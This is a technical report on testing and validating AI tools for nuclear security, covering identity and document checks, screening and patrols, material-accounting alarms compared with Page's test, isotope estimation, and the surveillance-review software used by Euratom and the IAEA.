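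Morphing is harder to stop. An attacker and an accomplice blend their photographs into one picture that resembles both, and the accomplice uses it to apply for a passport. If the passport office accepts pictures that applicants supply, it may issue a genuine passport that both can use. The paper, printing and number will all be correct, and the issuer will confirm them.

Software can look for morphing in the passport photograph alone or compare the photograph with a live picture of the holder. Grother reports that the first method can detect morphs made by programs represented in its training data, but does not generalise to unfamiliar programs. Comparing the two pictures generalises better because the software can use information about the person's identity as well as flaws in the image. This comparison requires a dedicated morph detector, because morphs are designed to pass ordinary face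 comparison.

The weakness of the first method probably extends to certificates and bank statements that AI has generated from scratch, which usually have no face to compare. A detector that catches nearly every forgery from last year's tools may miss those from a new one. The site should therefore test the detector on forgeries from at least one program that the developer has never seen, and report the results for those forgeries separately.

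Even a perfect forgery detector would show only that a document looks genuine. Confirming the contents with the issuer provides stronger, though still incomplete, evidence.

| Document | What its appearance can show | What the issuer can confirm | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | The format and security features look right | The passport is valid and nobody has reported it stolen | The photograph is a morph, or the holder is a lookalike |
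| Degree or training certificate | The layout matches genuine examples | A person of that name passed the course | The applicant is using someone else's name |
| Criminal or employment record | There are no signs of editing | The record exists and is current | It belongs to someone else |
| Shipment papers | The form is complete and the signatures look right | The sender dispatched those containers with those seal numbers | The contents differ from the papers |

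Staff should contact the issuer using details they already have, because a forger can print a false telephone number on a certificate. For a shipment, they should call the sending site's known office and then check the containers, seals and weights themselves. AI can read the papers and flag a seal number that differs from the sender's list, but it cannot confirm that the containers hold the right material.

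Software that checks background records also has to decide which ones belong to the applicant. If 2,000 people share her name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, there is about a 9% chance that at least one of the others has the same date of birth. A conviction under her name and date of birth is therefore a reason to look for an address or a fingerprint and to ask her about it, but not enough to reject her.

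A document checker is most useful for deciding which papers to examine first. Its approval is a weaker check than calling the issuer, so a site weakens its screening if it lets the software replace those calls.

### Screening and patrols

Unlike document checkers, entry screening systems and autonomous patrols often act with limited human intervention, as Baweja and colleagues note. Many of them therefore fall in region four of the regulators' chart.

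The site can still choose how much the software decides alone. If a guard inspects every X-ray image and the software only adds warnings, a dangerous item gets through only when both miss it. A guard who misses 20% of such items and software that misses 10% would together miss 2% if their errors were independent. If the software instead clears bags by itself and the guard looks only at those it flags, the site saves labour, but the miss rate is at least 10%.

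In both cases, the site has to send harmless test items through the scanner to measure how many are missed. Some should be taken apart, hidden behind metal tools or packed in equipment that workers carry.

A patrol robot's schedule also limits what it can detect, largely regardless of how good its AI is. If the robot passes a fence every 30 minutes and an intruder needs five minutes there, even a robot with perfect detection will meet the intruder only about one time in six. An insider who knows the timetable can reduce that chance to zero. Site managers therefore need to test the route and its timing as well as the software, and keep fixed sensors where a short gap in coverage would matter. Robots should also not identify people from small, distant images of their faces, because such images can produce false matches.

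### A working day at one gate

A hypothetical site has 5,000 entries a day through turnstiles that check a badge and a face. At the 1.08% error rate from the NIST tests, 54 authorised workers would fail on their first attempt. If a second picture clears two-thirds of them, 18 will go to a guard. At two minutes each, that is 36 minutes of guard time a day, but much of it may come at the change of shift.

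| Event | What the gate does alone | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Valid badge and matching face | Opens the turnstile | Nothing at the time; supervisors review samples later |
| Poor picture or first mismatch | Asks for another picture | Nothing yet |
| Second mismatch | Stays shut and calls a guard | The guard checks identity by other means |
| Possible mask, photograph or false video | Stays shut and alerts a guard | The guard examines the person and the camera |
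| Watch-list match | Stays shut and alerts a guard | A supervisor compares the records before anyone accuses the visitor |
| Badge that is already inside | Stays shut and raises an alarm | The guard finds out which person holds the real badge |
| Suspicious item in a bag | Holds the bag | A guard searches it |
| Entry to a store of nuclear material | Checks both employees' badges and faces | A guard also confirms that both have work there |

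The guard should call the employee's supervisor, check the shift roster and ask the employee about her work, because these checks would add more than comparing the same two faces again. According to Grother, software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially if the people are tired, hurried or untrained. People may do better with faces they know well.

The site also needs to limit how long a false non-match can delay someone. It might give the guard five minutes to resolve the problem, then bring in a supervisor, who has another ten. If they still can't confirm the employee's identity, the employee waits outside the protected area, paid and free to leave. The gate must not open just because the time has run out, or an impostor could get in by waiting. Anyone the gate rejects repeatedly should get a new enrolment photograph.

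Emergency exits must not depend on the model. An employee escaping a fire may be wearing a smoke hood or have an injured face, and the network may be down. The doors should release mechanically from the inside, without a badge, a face match or a guard's approval. Because a thief could set off an alarm to get out, exits can lead to a safe, fenced assembly area where guards count people and check for nuclear material. Fire crews and paramedics will not be in the face database, so the site needs a way to admit them under escort.

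### What to test before opening the gate

Baweja and colleagues provide one checklist for identity and document systems and another for access control and patrols. Both include testing before purchase and during use. The last column below gives a test of whether a site has met each principle.

| Principle | Identities and documents | Access control and patrols | A test for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
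| Accountability | Trained staff review results before deciding | Continuous oversight, with the power to intervene at once | A guard stops a wrongful entry during a drill |
| Fairness | Other ways to verify identity | Regular tests across groups, with suspension if disparities appear | Compare both errors by group against limits set beforehand |
| Privacy | Secure collection, storage and disposal of papers and face images | Surveillance only where security needs it, with notice to those affected | Find and delete one person's data, including copies |
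| Abuse | Access by role, with a log of searches | Overlapping controls and attacks by qualified outside testers | Try masks, stolen badges and false video |
| Explanation | Records of results, decisions and reasons for overruling the system | Detailed logs of every decision | Reconstruct a refusal from the log alone |
| Safety | Procedures for doubtful results and outages | Barriers, collision avoidance and emergency shutdown | Cut the power with people on both sides |
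| Performance | Both error rates, across groups and document types | Trials in varied weather, lighting and situations | Run the trials described below |

To measure false non-matches, the site could ask 1,000 employees to use the gate in their normal clothing and equipment, by day and at night. If 11 fail on the first attempt, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.8%. The site should count people rather than entries, and report separate results for hard hats, glasses and bad weather. If respirators cause most of the failures, a rule that people remove them at the gate may work better than new software.

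A site can test for false matches by comparing its employees' photographs with one another, since nobody can stage millions of entries by impostors. Photographs of 5,000 people make about 12.5 million pairs, so a true false-match rate of one in a million would produce about 12 false matches. Pairs of the same sex, similar age and similar background should be examined separately, because comparisons between very different people make the system look more accurate than it is. The measured rate is only an estimate, because the pairs are not fully independent and enrolment photographs are usually better than gate pictures, but the test will still identify particular colleagues who could pass as each other.

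Volunteers should then try to enter with the badges of those lookalikes, as a determined insider would. Trials of a robot would include rain, fog, blocked paths and a person stepping in front of it.

Baweja and colleagues want regular audits and unannounced tests once the system is in use. They also say sites should suspend a system when disparities between groups appear. This rule needs a numerical limit, since a large enough test will nearly always find some difference. Suspending the system also requires enough guards to process everyone without it, and NPSA warns that security staff can lose skills when a tool performs well. The site could run one shift a month with only badges and guards, which would keep the guards in practice and show how long the queue becomes.

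## Can AI find missing nuclear material in the accounts?

Accounts reveal a loss only when it is large compared with the measurement errors. AI that reads the same accounts has the same limit. It can help only if it uses more data than material accountants' existing statistical tests do, or uses the same data better.

### The balance and its error

For one plant over one period, the calculation is:

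MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

For the example plant in the first section, that was 100 + 40 − 30 − 109.6 = 0.4 kg of plutonium. Operators of a store of sealed fuel assemblies can count the items and should get exactly zero, but operators of a plant that handles powders or liquids have to measure them. The scales are slightly off, a sample from a tank may not represent the whole tank, and the laboratory analysis adds its own error. Some material also leaves in waste that is hard to measure.

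The standard deviation of MUF, written σ, is the typical size of these errors combined. If nothing is missing, about two-thirds of balances will fall within one σ of zero. Suppose each of the four amounts in the example has an independent error of 1%. The errors are then 1, 0.4, 0.3 and 1.1 kg, and they combine as follows:

σ = √(1² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.6 kg

A MUF of 0.4 kg is only a quarter of that and gives no reason for suspicion.

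Whether measurement errors cancel matters as much as their size. Suppose a plant receives 8 tonnes of plutonium in 100 equal batches and measures each with a 1% error. If the errors are random, some measurements are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel and the total is off by about 8 kg. If one badly calibrated instrument makes the same 1% error every time, the total is off by 80 kg. This is called systematic error, and repeating the measurement does not reduce it.

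### What one balance can detect

The standard test raises an alarm when MUF exceeds 1.645σ, which happens in 5% of balances when nothing is missing. A loss of *L* kilograms raises the average MUF from zero to *L*, so the chance of an alarm becomes:

Φ(*L*/σ − 1.645)

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For a loss of 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity, the results are:

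| σ | MUF that triggers an alarm | Chance of detecting the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 kg | 3.9 kg | 95% |
| 4 kg | 6.6 kg | 64% |
| 8 kg | 13 kg | 26% |
| 80 kg | 132 kg | 6% |

The last row is for a plant that handles 8 tonnes in the period with an overall uncertainty of 1%. Its test is hardly better than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time. *The Power of Priors* (Shoman and Honnold, 2022) works through the same calculation in reverse. A loss has to be about 3.3 times σ to be detected 95% of the time with 5% false alarms. For the last plant, that is about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

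When the errors are normally distributed and σ is known, the threshold test is the most powerful test possible at its false-alarm rate. No model, including a neural network, can therefore improve on these figures using only the MUF from that one balance.

AI could do better with extra data. Shoman and Honnold, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, looked at process monitoring data such as temperatures, pressures and tank levels. They reason that such a signal is better evidence of theft than a single balance only if a theft shifts the signal more, relative to its noise, than it shifts MUF. If the standard deviation of MUF is 4 kg, an 8 kg theft shifts MUF by two standard deviations. A pressure reading would be better evidence if the same theft shifted it by three.

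All this assumes that the operator has not falsified the figures. An operator who removes 8 kg and understates receipts by 8 kg will have a MUF of about zero, and a model trained on those records will treat them as normal. Inspectors therefore take their own measurements and use cameras and seals as an independent check.

### Tests over many balances

A plant that closes its accounts once a year may not discover a January theft until December. With near-real-time accounting, which dates from at least the early 1980s, the plant closes them far more often, for example every week.

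If the plant that handles 8 tonnes a year runs for 50 weeks, with about 100 kg in its tanks at any time, it processes 160 kg each week. With a 1% error on that amount and on each inventory, the weekly σ is about 2.1 kg. A theft of 8 kg in one week would shift that week's balance by almost four standard deviations.

However, if each of the 50 tests a year had a 5% false-alarm rate and the results were independent, 92% of years would include at least one false alarm. To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5%, the plant has to raise its weekly threshold to about 3.1σ. It would then detect the sudden theft about 75% of the time, still far better than 6%.

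Slow theft is harder to detect. Someone who spreads the 8 kg over the year takes 160 g a week, less than a tenth of the weekly σ. A 1% calibration error on the weekly throughput shifts every balance by 1.6 kg, ten times the weekly theft, and looks just like a steady loss or gain.

Measurement errors also carry over from one week to the next. If staff overestimate one week's closing inventory, that week's MUF is too low. The next week opens with the same figure, so its MUF is too high. Accountants correct for this with a transformation called SITMUF (standardised independent transformed MUF). They use the known measurement uncertainties and the earlier balances to predict the next MUF, assuming nothing is missing. They then subtract the prediction from the actual MUF and divide by the standard deviation of the difference. If nothing is missing, the results are independent, with a mean of zero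 and a standard deviation of one.

Page's test, published by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, looks for a trend in these results. It keeps a running sum:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the latest SITMUF value and *k* is a small allowance that pulls the sum back towards zero when nothing is missing. Page's test raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the false-alarm rate is roughly 5% over 50 weeks. Suppose the values for eight weeks are 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.9, 1.4, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.3. None would trigger the single-balance test, but the sum reaches 5.7 in the eighth week, so Page's test raises an alarm.

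Any AI system for material accounting has to be measured against Page's test on SITMUF. Shoman and Honnold point out that no simple formula gives the test's detection rate, so the comparison requires experiments.

### Unusual transactions

One use of machine learning is to look for unusual transactions in the records rather than for missing kilograms. Software describes each transaction by features such as the amount, time, sender and receiver. It can then reduce these to a few summary measures and group similar transactions. It flags any transfer that fits no group, such as an unusually small one between two areas that rarely exchange material. Baweja and colleagues expect this to be particularly useful against protracted theft, which is hard for a person to notice in a large database. *Machine Learning Approaches for Nuclear Material Accounting Data from Irradiation and Reprocessing*, a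 conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also describes safeguards data as well suited to such methods.

Measurement error matters less when AI looks for suspicious patterns of transfers, because these can stand out even when every weight is uncertain. But a thief who scoops powder out of a tank and records nothing creates no transaction to flag. Only a measurement of the tank or a change in the process could reveal that theft.

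### Models of a plant's normal behaviour

*Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) applies a sequential test to several kinds of observation of an enrichment facility at once. The algorithm first learns the normal patterns, then compares each new set of observations with them. Yılmaz, Hou and Hero evaluated it in simulation. The Sandia teams also used simulation, and tested a similar idea in more detail.

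The Sandia work concerns PUREX plants, which dissolve spent fuel and separate the plutonium and uranium chemically. Such plants need precise laboratory analysis of many samples, which is slow and expensive. The researchers wanted to find out whether AI could use cheaper, less precise measurements instead. Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021), in *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*, describe a system with three steps:

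1. Neural networks learn how each part of the plant normally behaves, then predict its output. For the separation columns, the network uses the previous 200 hours of input.
2. A program called an isolation forest examines the differences between predictions and measurements. It splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one point from the rest. Unusual points separate quickly.
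3. The system raises an alarm if it finds many unusual points in a short time, such as 10 of the last 15.

The system uses unsupervised detection, which means it needs no examples of theft. This is useful because nobody could list every way to steal nuclear material from a plant.

*Advances in Machine Learning for Safeguarding a PUREX Reprocessing Facility* (Shoman and Cipiti, 2020) compared an earlier version with Page's test. In a simulated plant, a thief removed 8 kg of plutonium and substituted other material. The measurements had random and systematic errors of 1%. The table shows how often each method detected the loss.

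| Duration of the theft | Page's test, separate calibration | AI, separate calibration | Page's test, cross-calibration | AI, cross-calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 balance period | 62% | 7% | 74% | 100% |
| 1.5 balance periods | 22% | 4% | 45% | 100% |
| 2 balance periods | 23% | 5% | 33% | 99% |

When the sensors were calibrated separately, which is close to current practice, the AI was almost useless. When they were cross-calibrated, meaning adjusted against one another so that they all had the same bias, the AI detected nearly everything and easily beat Page's test.

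The difference arises because the AI compares signals from different parts of the plant. If the sensor at the entrance reads 1% high and the one at the exit reads 2% low, the mismatch can look like a loss or hide one. When every sensor reads 1% high, the comparison still works. Shoman and colleagues found the same pattern in their fuller study, where the AI did worse than the traditional test when the sensors were not cross-calibrated. Sandia simulated the cross-calibration, so a real plant would first have to show that it could keep sensors on radioactive equipment matched for months.

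The favourable results also assumed plenty of training data, a well-chosen alarm rule and no disturbances in the plant. None of these is easy to arrange:

- The standard training set contained 100 simulated operating years. Detection of the harder losses dropped sharply with less data, and each of the two learning stages needed its own supply.
- After a simulated disturbance, the networks' predictions did not return to their earlier accuracy, even when the disturbance was meant to be temporary. The plant would have to retrain them, and a thief could act in the meantime.
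- Several alarm rules met the same 5% false-alarm target, but their detection rates for the most abrupt loss differed by 23%. A rule that needs 30 unusual hourly readings can easily miss a theft that takes 20 hours.

*Impact Of Safeguards Measurement Errors On Deep Neural Networks* (Shoman and Burr, 2021) suggests more generally that neural networks with standard training cannot outperform the established tests, given the usual errors in safeguards measurements. This does not contradict the 100% in the table, because cross-calibration changes the errors themselves. The result suggests spending money on instruments before spending it on a larger network.

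### Models trained on examples of theft

A supervised model learns from labelled examples of both normal operation and theft. Evans (2024), in *Safeguards applications*, calls such examples essential for improving performance. Real examples are unavailable, so developers have to invent examples.

Shoman and Honnold did this for a simulated enrichment plant with 144 signals. They divided each year into 200-hour windows and trained a network to label each window as normal or as a loss. The three test losses ranged from abrupt and easy to detect to subtle and hard to detect. The scores below are F1 scores (1 is perfect), not detection probabilities.

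| Losses used in training | No loss | Easy loss | Medium loss | Hard loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Medium only | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Hard only | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Large loss everywhere at once | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Different random losses everywhere at once | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

In the first three rows, the network detects the kind of theft it was trained on and almost nothing else. A supplier who tested it only on that kind of theft could advertise a score of 0.99.

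For the last two rows, the team trained the network on deliberately unrealistic losses at many places. The random losses gave the best result on the hard case that was not in its training data. An analysis showed that the trained network relied on measurements that indicate mass, which do change when material disappears.

But the improvement came with many false alarms. Every window in the no-loss test is normal, so a score of 0.87 means the network labelled about 23% of normal windows as losses. A plant with about 44 such windows a year would get about ten false alarms. A fair comparison would lower the network's sensitivity until it met the same yearly false-alarm limit as Page's test, then measure how many thefts it still detected.

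### Estimating isotopes from gamma rays

AI can also help with the measurements that go into the balance. A scale measures how much uranium is in a container but not how much of it is uranium-235, the isotope that matters most for weapons. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so software can estimate the mixture from the spectrum, the number of rays detected at each energy. The spectrum also depends on the shape of the material and any metal around it, because the material and the metal absorb some energies more than others.

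In *Machine Learning technique for isotopic determination of radioisotopes using HPGe γ-ray spectra*, Khatiwada, Klasky and colleagues (2023) tested several machine learning methods at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The methods were intended for emergency response, where responders may not know what is inside an object or around it. The team trained the models on simulated spectra of spheres, cylinders and hollow shells, with and without shielding.

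When the training and test spectra both came from unshielded cylinders, the average error in the isotope fraction was about half a percentage point or less. For most methods, the average error rose to 10 to 15 points when models trained on unshielded spheres were tested on unshielded cylinders. An error of that size could make uranium enriched to 5% look like 15% or 20%. Errors were even larger when models trained on shielded shells were tested on shielded cylinders.

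Unfamiliar shielding had a similar effect. Models trained on unshielded cylinders and tested on shielded ones had average errors of 5 to 10 points for plutonium and 10 to 15 for uranium. When the models were trained on shielded cylinders and tested on unshielded ones, the error was below one point for most methods, because the varied training data had prepared them for the simpler case. Training on all the shapes and shielding together also reduced most errors, but a plant cannot include containers that nobody has anticipated in its training data.

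The team then measured real objects, including uranium and plutonium oxides, depleted uranium shells and a 4.5 kg plutonium ball, and compared the models with FRAM, an established analysis program. FRAM had done much worse than the best models on simulated spectra, with average errors of 7.4 points for plutonium and 11 for uranium. On real measurements, the best model, a neural network, was only about as accurate as FRAM.

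The ranking of the models changed too. In the combined simulations for uranium, a random forest had an average error of 0.4 points, while a neural network had 2.7 points even with background radiation removed. The neural network did better on real objects, so choosing a model by its simulated score would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

For accounting, an isotope model therefore needs tests on real containers of every type the plant uses. It should also give no estimate when a spectrum looks unlike its training data. A wrong estimate that enters the balance adds to MUF, and the error is systematic if the same model measures every container of one type.

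### Tests before the alarm goes live

A plant considering an AI loss alarm should first set a limit on false alarms, such as a 5% chance of one or more in a year. It should then set Page's test and the AI each to that full limit and test them separately on the same data. Otherwise the method with the more sensitive setting will appear better.

Estimating the false-alarm rate takes many simulated years. The Sandia datasets contained about 100 each. If a system raises false alarms in five of 100 years, its true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If it raises them in 100 of 2,000 years, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. Only a simulator can supply that many years, but it may not match the plant, so the plant should also run the AI on whatever real records it has. If alarms are much more frequent in those records, the simulator has left something out.

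The test losses should include 8 kg taken over a day, a week, a month or a year, from different parts of the plant, with and without substitution. Results should be reported separately for each combination. Measurement errors should include separate calibration biases for each sensor, since the AI's success in the Sandia comparison depended on them. Some test losses should be of kinds the developers did not use in training.

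Even if the AI performs better, the plant must still decide how to use it alongside Page's test. Two independent alarms, each with a 5% yearly false alarm rate, would together give false alarms in nearly 10% of years. To keep the total at 5%, each rate could be set at about 2.5%. For the single balance with a σ of 4 kg, that change alone would cut the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss from 64% to 52%. An AI alarm that adds little therefore weakens the plant's existing protection. A plant that is unsure could leave the statistical alarm unchanged and use the AI only to suggest where to look after that alarm sounds.

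### What synthetic accounts leave out

The IAEA's synthetic accounting data let outside researchers work on realistic problems without access to secret records. The data are less suitable for proving that an alarm works. A generator trained on real accounts reproduces their patterns, and those accounts contain no labelled thefts. It may also produce records that look plausible individually but are inconsistent with each other, such as a shipment with no matching receipt. A detector could learn to spot these flaws instead of signs that material is missing.

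Process-based simulators avoid that problem because they follow material from tank to tank, but they simplify the plant. To test how much this matters, Shoman and Honnold trained a network on data whose average temperatures and pressures differed from those in the test data. Performance barely changed because the network hardly used those signals, but they expected a similar shift in the mass signals to reduce performance substantially. A simulator may therefore need to be accurate only for the signals the network relies on, but someone has to identify those signals. Shoman and colleagues also expected their system to transfer poorly even to another PUREX plant, since equipment and layout differ.

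A useful compromise is to subtract an invented loss from real records of a period that staff have checked carefully, so that the measurement errors are real. This works well for testing balances but less well for process signals, because someone still has to work out how the theft would have changed the pressure or temperature. A generator of synthetic accounts can leak its training data, so the owner should check the accounts for copied records before releasing them.

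### From an alarm to an explanation

Before a plant uses AI for this, PNNL's researchers want it to have digital accounts with good historical data, and staff who understand both accounting and data analysis. Their checklist then covers the same seven principles as for the other uses.

| Principle | PNNL's recommendation for material accounting |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Set out who investigates and responds to alerts, with full documentation |
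| Fairness | Consider what the plant was doing, so that normal variation does not look suspicious |
| Privacy | Use the data only for accounting, apart from any evaluation of staff |
| Abuse | Protect the system in several layers, restrict access, and have people review the logs |
| Explanation | Show which patterns triggered the alert, with the relevant data |
| Safety | Keep traditional accounting running alongside, with regular exercises |
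| Performance | Test realistic diversions that vary in method, quantity and duration |

The checklist calls for few false alarms but sets no limit, and it includes no check that the AI outperforms Page's test. A plant should add both. The most important recommendation is to keep traditional accounting, because the AI performed very badly in Sandia's trials with separately calibrated sensors.

A useful alert would read something like "The plutonium buffer tank held 2 kg less than predicted from Tuesday to Thursday". It would also identify the sensors, the prediction and the model version, so that another analyst could reproduce the result. A list of the signals that most influenced the model helps an investigator decide where to start, but does not show that material is missing.

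The investigation should follow an order that the plant has agreed in advance, with a deadline for each step:

1. Staff stop shipments from the affected area and preserve the data.
2. An accountant who did not make the original entries looks for mistakes, such as swapped digits or a transfer recorded twice.
3. Engineers check the sensors and ask whether a leak, a cleaning operation or a change of fuel could explain the difference.
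4. The plant measures the tank again by another method and sends samples to a laboratory.
5. If the difference remains, staff search pipes, filters and waste, and security staff examine who had access.

Without the deadlines, a plant could keep looking for an innocent explanation while the material is moved further away. Whoever closes the case should record the evidence for the explanation, since "sensor fault" is easy to write and a thief may have caused the fault. Under safeguards, inspectors must also take their own samples and measurements before accepting the operator's explanation.

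## How have inspectorates validated AI that reviews images and documents?

Inspectorates have published much more about how their AI tools work than about how often the tools are wrong. The fullest account describes the Next Generation Model Trainer, software that helps Euratom's inspectors find the relevant parts of surveillance footage. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, developed the software and announced in May 2026 that Euratom was deploying it.

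### A separate model for every camera

In Luxembourg, Euratom's inspectors review the footage to confirm that operators used material as they had declared. Depending on the site, they may look for a crane lowering a container into a pool or someone opening a hatch.

*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why surveillance review is hard for machine learning. No pretrained models exist for the objects that matter in safeguards, the objects and activities vary greatly between facilities, and labelling enough examples takes a long time. Inspectorates also can't send the labelling to an outside company because the images are too sensitive, according to *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, 2023).

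The JRC team therefore decided against one general model and trains a small one for each camera and each area of interest in its picture. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2024), in *Active learning for image retrieval via visual similarity metrics and semantic features*, describe a method of this kind that takes only minutes to train for one camera. In outline, it works like this:

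1. The inspector marks an area of the picture, such as a hatch, and chooses an example image.
2. A large vision model, which has already learned from other images, turns each picture into a list of numbers. Pictures with similar content get similar lists.
3. The inspector labels a few pictures as similar to the example or different from it.
4. The software copies each label to other pictures that closely resemble the labelled one, which is called label propagation. It compares the pictures themselves as well as their lists of numbers, so that it copies fewer labels to the wrong pictures.
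5. A small classifier learns to separate the two groups.
6. The software chooses more pictures for the inspector to label, typically the ones it is least sure about, and training continues. This is called active learning.

A fixed camera always shows the same scene, so the classifier has much less to learn than a general model would. The inspector also controls what the classifier learns. But an inspectorate with hundreds of cameras ends up with hundreds of models, each of which can fail in its own way.

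The choice of example affects what the model can miss. If the inspector asks for pictures that resemble a fuel container, the model may miss someone who moves fuel in a toolbox. Asking for anything that differs from the undisturbed scene would catch the toolbox but also flag every cleaner. The 2024 method can search for both known and unknown objects, but only within the area the inspector marks, so it can miss relevant activity if that area is too small.

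The labels collected during training are a poor test of the finished model because active learning picks out difficult images, not a random sample. An error rate calculated from those images would not apply to the rest of the footage. Testers need a separate stretch of footage that inspectors have reviewed in full. The 2024 paper tested the method on three tasks from a nuclear facility and found high precision and recall with few labels. These results are encouraging, but three tasks at one facility are not enough to establish how the method performs across Europe.

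### What the fall from 700 to 11 measures

The tool can cut the number of events that inspectors review manually over six months from 700 to 11, a 98% reduction, while still finding everything that matters, according to the Joint Research Centre's *The JRC explains* (2026).

The reduction from 700 events to 11 measures how many events the tool removes, not whether it keeps the relevant ones. Software that discarded 689 events at random would achieve the same reduction, but a single relevant event would have only a 1.6% chance of being among the 11 that remained. The saving in working time can also be smaller than the reduction in events. If an inspector needs 30 seconds to dismiss an irrelevant event and 20 minutes to check each of the 11 against the operator's declaration, reviewing all 700 would take about nine and a half hours, and reviewing only the 11 would take more than three and a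 half. The tool would save about 61% of the time, before counting the time needed to train and test the model.

The claim that the tool misses nothing needs separate evidence. The JRC's announcement does not name the facility, say how many cameras produced the 700 events or explain how anyone established that the other 689 were irrelevant. It does say that the models go through lengthy testing with inspectors after their initial training.

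The JRC built the tool, so it has an interest in the answer. The 2026 paper also has four authors from the Commission department that runs Euratom's inspections and six from the IAEA, and its abstract reports a validation campaign at the inspectorates. Because the intended users were involved, the evidence is stronger than a developer's private trial would be, though they also helped to produce the tool. The abstract gives no error rates. The campaign would support the JRC's claim only if inspectors judged all the events without seeing the tool's selection, and the results included the number of relevant events and the number that the tool missed.

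Even a perfect result over those six months would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose inspectors reviewed all 700 events, found that 11 were relevant, and then saw that the tool had selected the same 11. The formula for a clean test gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate of:

1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 24%

If some of the 11 were false alarms, the test had fewer relevant events and the bound is even higher. To bring the bound just under 5%, the tool would have to find 59 relevant events without a miss, which would take almost three years at 11 per half-year.

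An inspectorate can collect 59 relevant events faster by combining results from many cameras. This tests the training method, but the combined result can look good even when a few models are bad. If 95 of 100 models miss 1% of relevant events and the other five miss half, the average miss rate is only about 3.5%. A reasonable compromise would be to validate the method on many different cameras, then give every new model a shorter test on footage that inspectors have already reviewed.

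### Checking the 689 discarded events

An inspectorate that uses such a tool could examine a random sample of the events it discards. How large the sample has to be depends on how many relevant events are among them. If exactly one of the 689 is relevant, the chance that a sample of *n* includes it is *n*/689. For *k* relevant events, the chance of including at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − *n*/689)^*k*

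| Relevant events among the 689 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one | Events left to review, with the 11 selected | Work saved, counted in events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 655 | 666 | 5% |
| 2 | 535 | 546 | 22% |
| 5 | About 310 | About 321 | 54% |
| 10 | About 180 | About 191 | 73% |
| 20 | About 95 | About 106 | 85% |

Spot checks can therefore catch a fault that repeats. If the operator introduces a container that the model never recognises, and it appears ten times, a sample of 180 will probably reveal the problem. But spot checks are very unlikely to catch a diversion that produces a single event unless the inspectors review nearly everything. A State trying to remove material undetected would have good reason to use as few movements as possible.

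Repeating the audit helps only slowly. Suppose inspectors sample 60 discarded events in each of 20 half-yearly reviews, and none of the 1,200 is relevant. The upper bound on the share of relevant events among the discarded ones is then about 0.25%. That still allows an average of 1.7 among every 689. (The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who sees a relevant event always recognises it.)

Inspectors can get more from the same hours by adding other checks. One that takes little extra work is to compare the tool's selections with the operator's declarations, because every declared movement in view of the camera should be among the selected events. If the operator declared eight such movements and the tool selected only seven of them, it missed one. However, someone hiding a movement will not declare it and may make it look different from the declared ones.

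As a second check, inspectors could insert recordings of unusual movements into a copy of the footage, including movements that involve containers or routes absent from the training data. They could also review the discarded events that the classifier came closest to selecting, which works well for finding borderline mistakes but poorly for finding events that the classifier rejected with high confidence.

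### The IAEA's cask detector

The IAEA has worked on the same problem. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes software that finds movements of spent-fuel casks in footage from power plants with CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. The casks are heavy shielded containers that carry fuel from cooling ponds to dry storage, and reviewing the footage is especially burdensome for inspectors.

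The inspectors' usual software detects motion by comparing pictures and flagging changes, so a passing worker or a flickering lamp can trigger it. The IAEA team instead trained neural networks to recognise cask movements. The networks run automatically on footage that the cameras transmit to dedicated servers. Inspectors see the flagged events in their ordinary review program, which can also start a report by filling in a list of predefined activities.

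Thomas and colleagues found the networks far more accurate than motion detection in their tests, but the abstract does not separate misses from false alarms. A motion detector will rarely miss something as large as a moving cask, so much of the improvement could have come from fewer false alarms caused by lamps and workers. That would save time without making a diversion easier to detect. The prefilled report has a similar weakness, since it has no line for an activity that nobody put on the list.

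*Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (2021), an earlier proof of concept, reports a mean average precision of 92.9% on 475 test images. The team labelled 2,384 images of cask areas from 23 cameras at five facilities and trained models on about 1,900 of them. Mean average precision combines precision and recall over many sensitivity settings, so 92.9% is not the share of casks that the software found.

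The test images were also chosen at random, which makes the test easier than real use. A cask that stands in front of a camera for an hour appears in many nearly identical pictures, and a random split can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. To estimate performance at a new site, a tester would train the model on four of the facilities and test it on all the images from the fifth.

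### Searching footage with words

In *FatCat*, a PNNL team (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) tried the general approach that the JRC avoided. They used multimodal foundation models, which are large models trained on both pictures and text. A reviewer can type a description, and the software looks for pictures that fit it. This could avoid much of the labelling at each site.

The team used the tools at a training exercise that produced images similar to those in safeguards. The software processed the images overnight, and the team presented the results on the last day. According to Puyleart and colleagues, participants in the audience responded well to the text prompts. Their response is evidence that inspectors might like using the software, but it doesn't show what the software missed.

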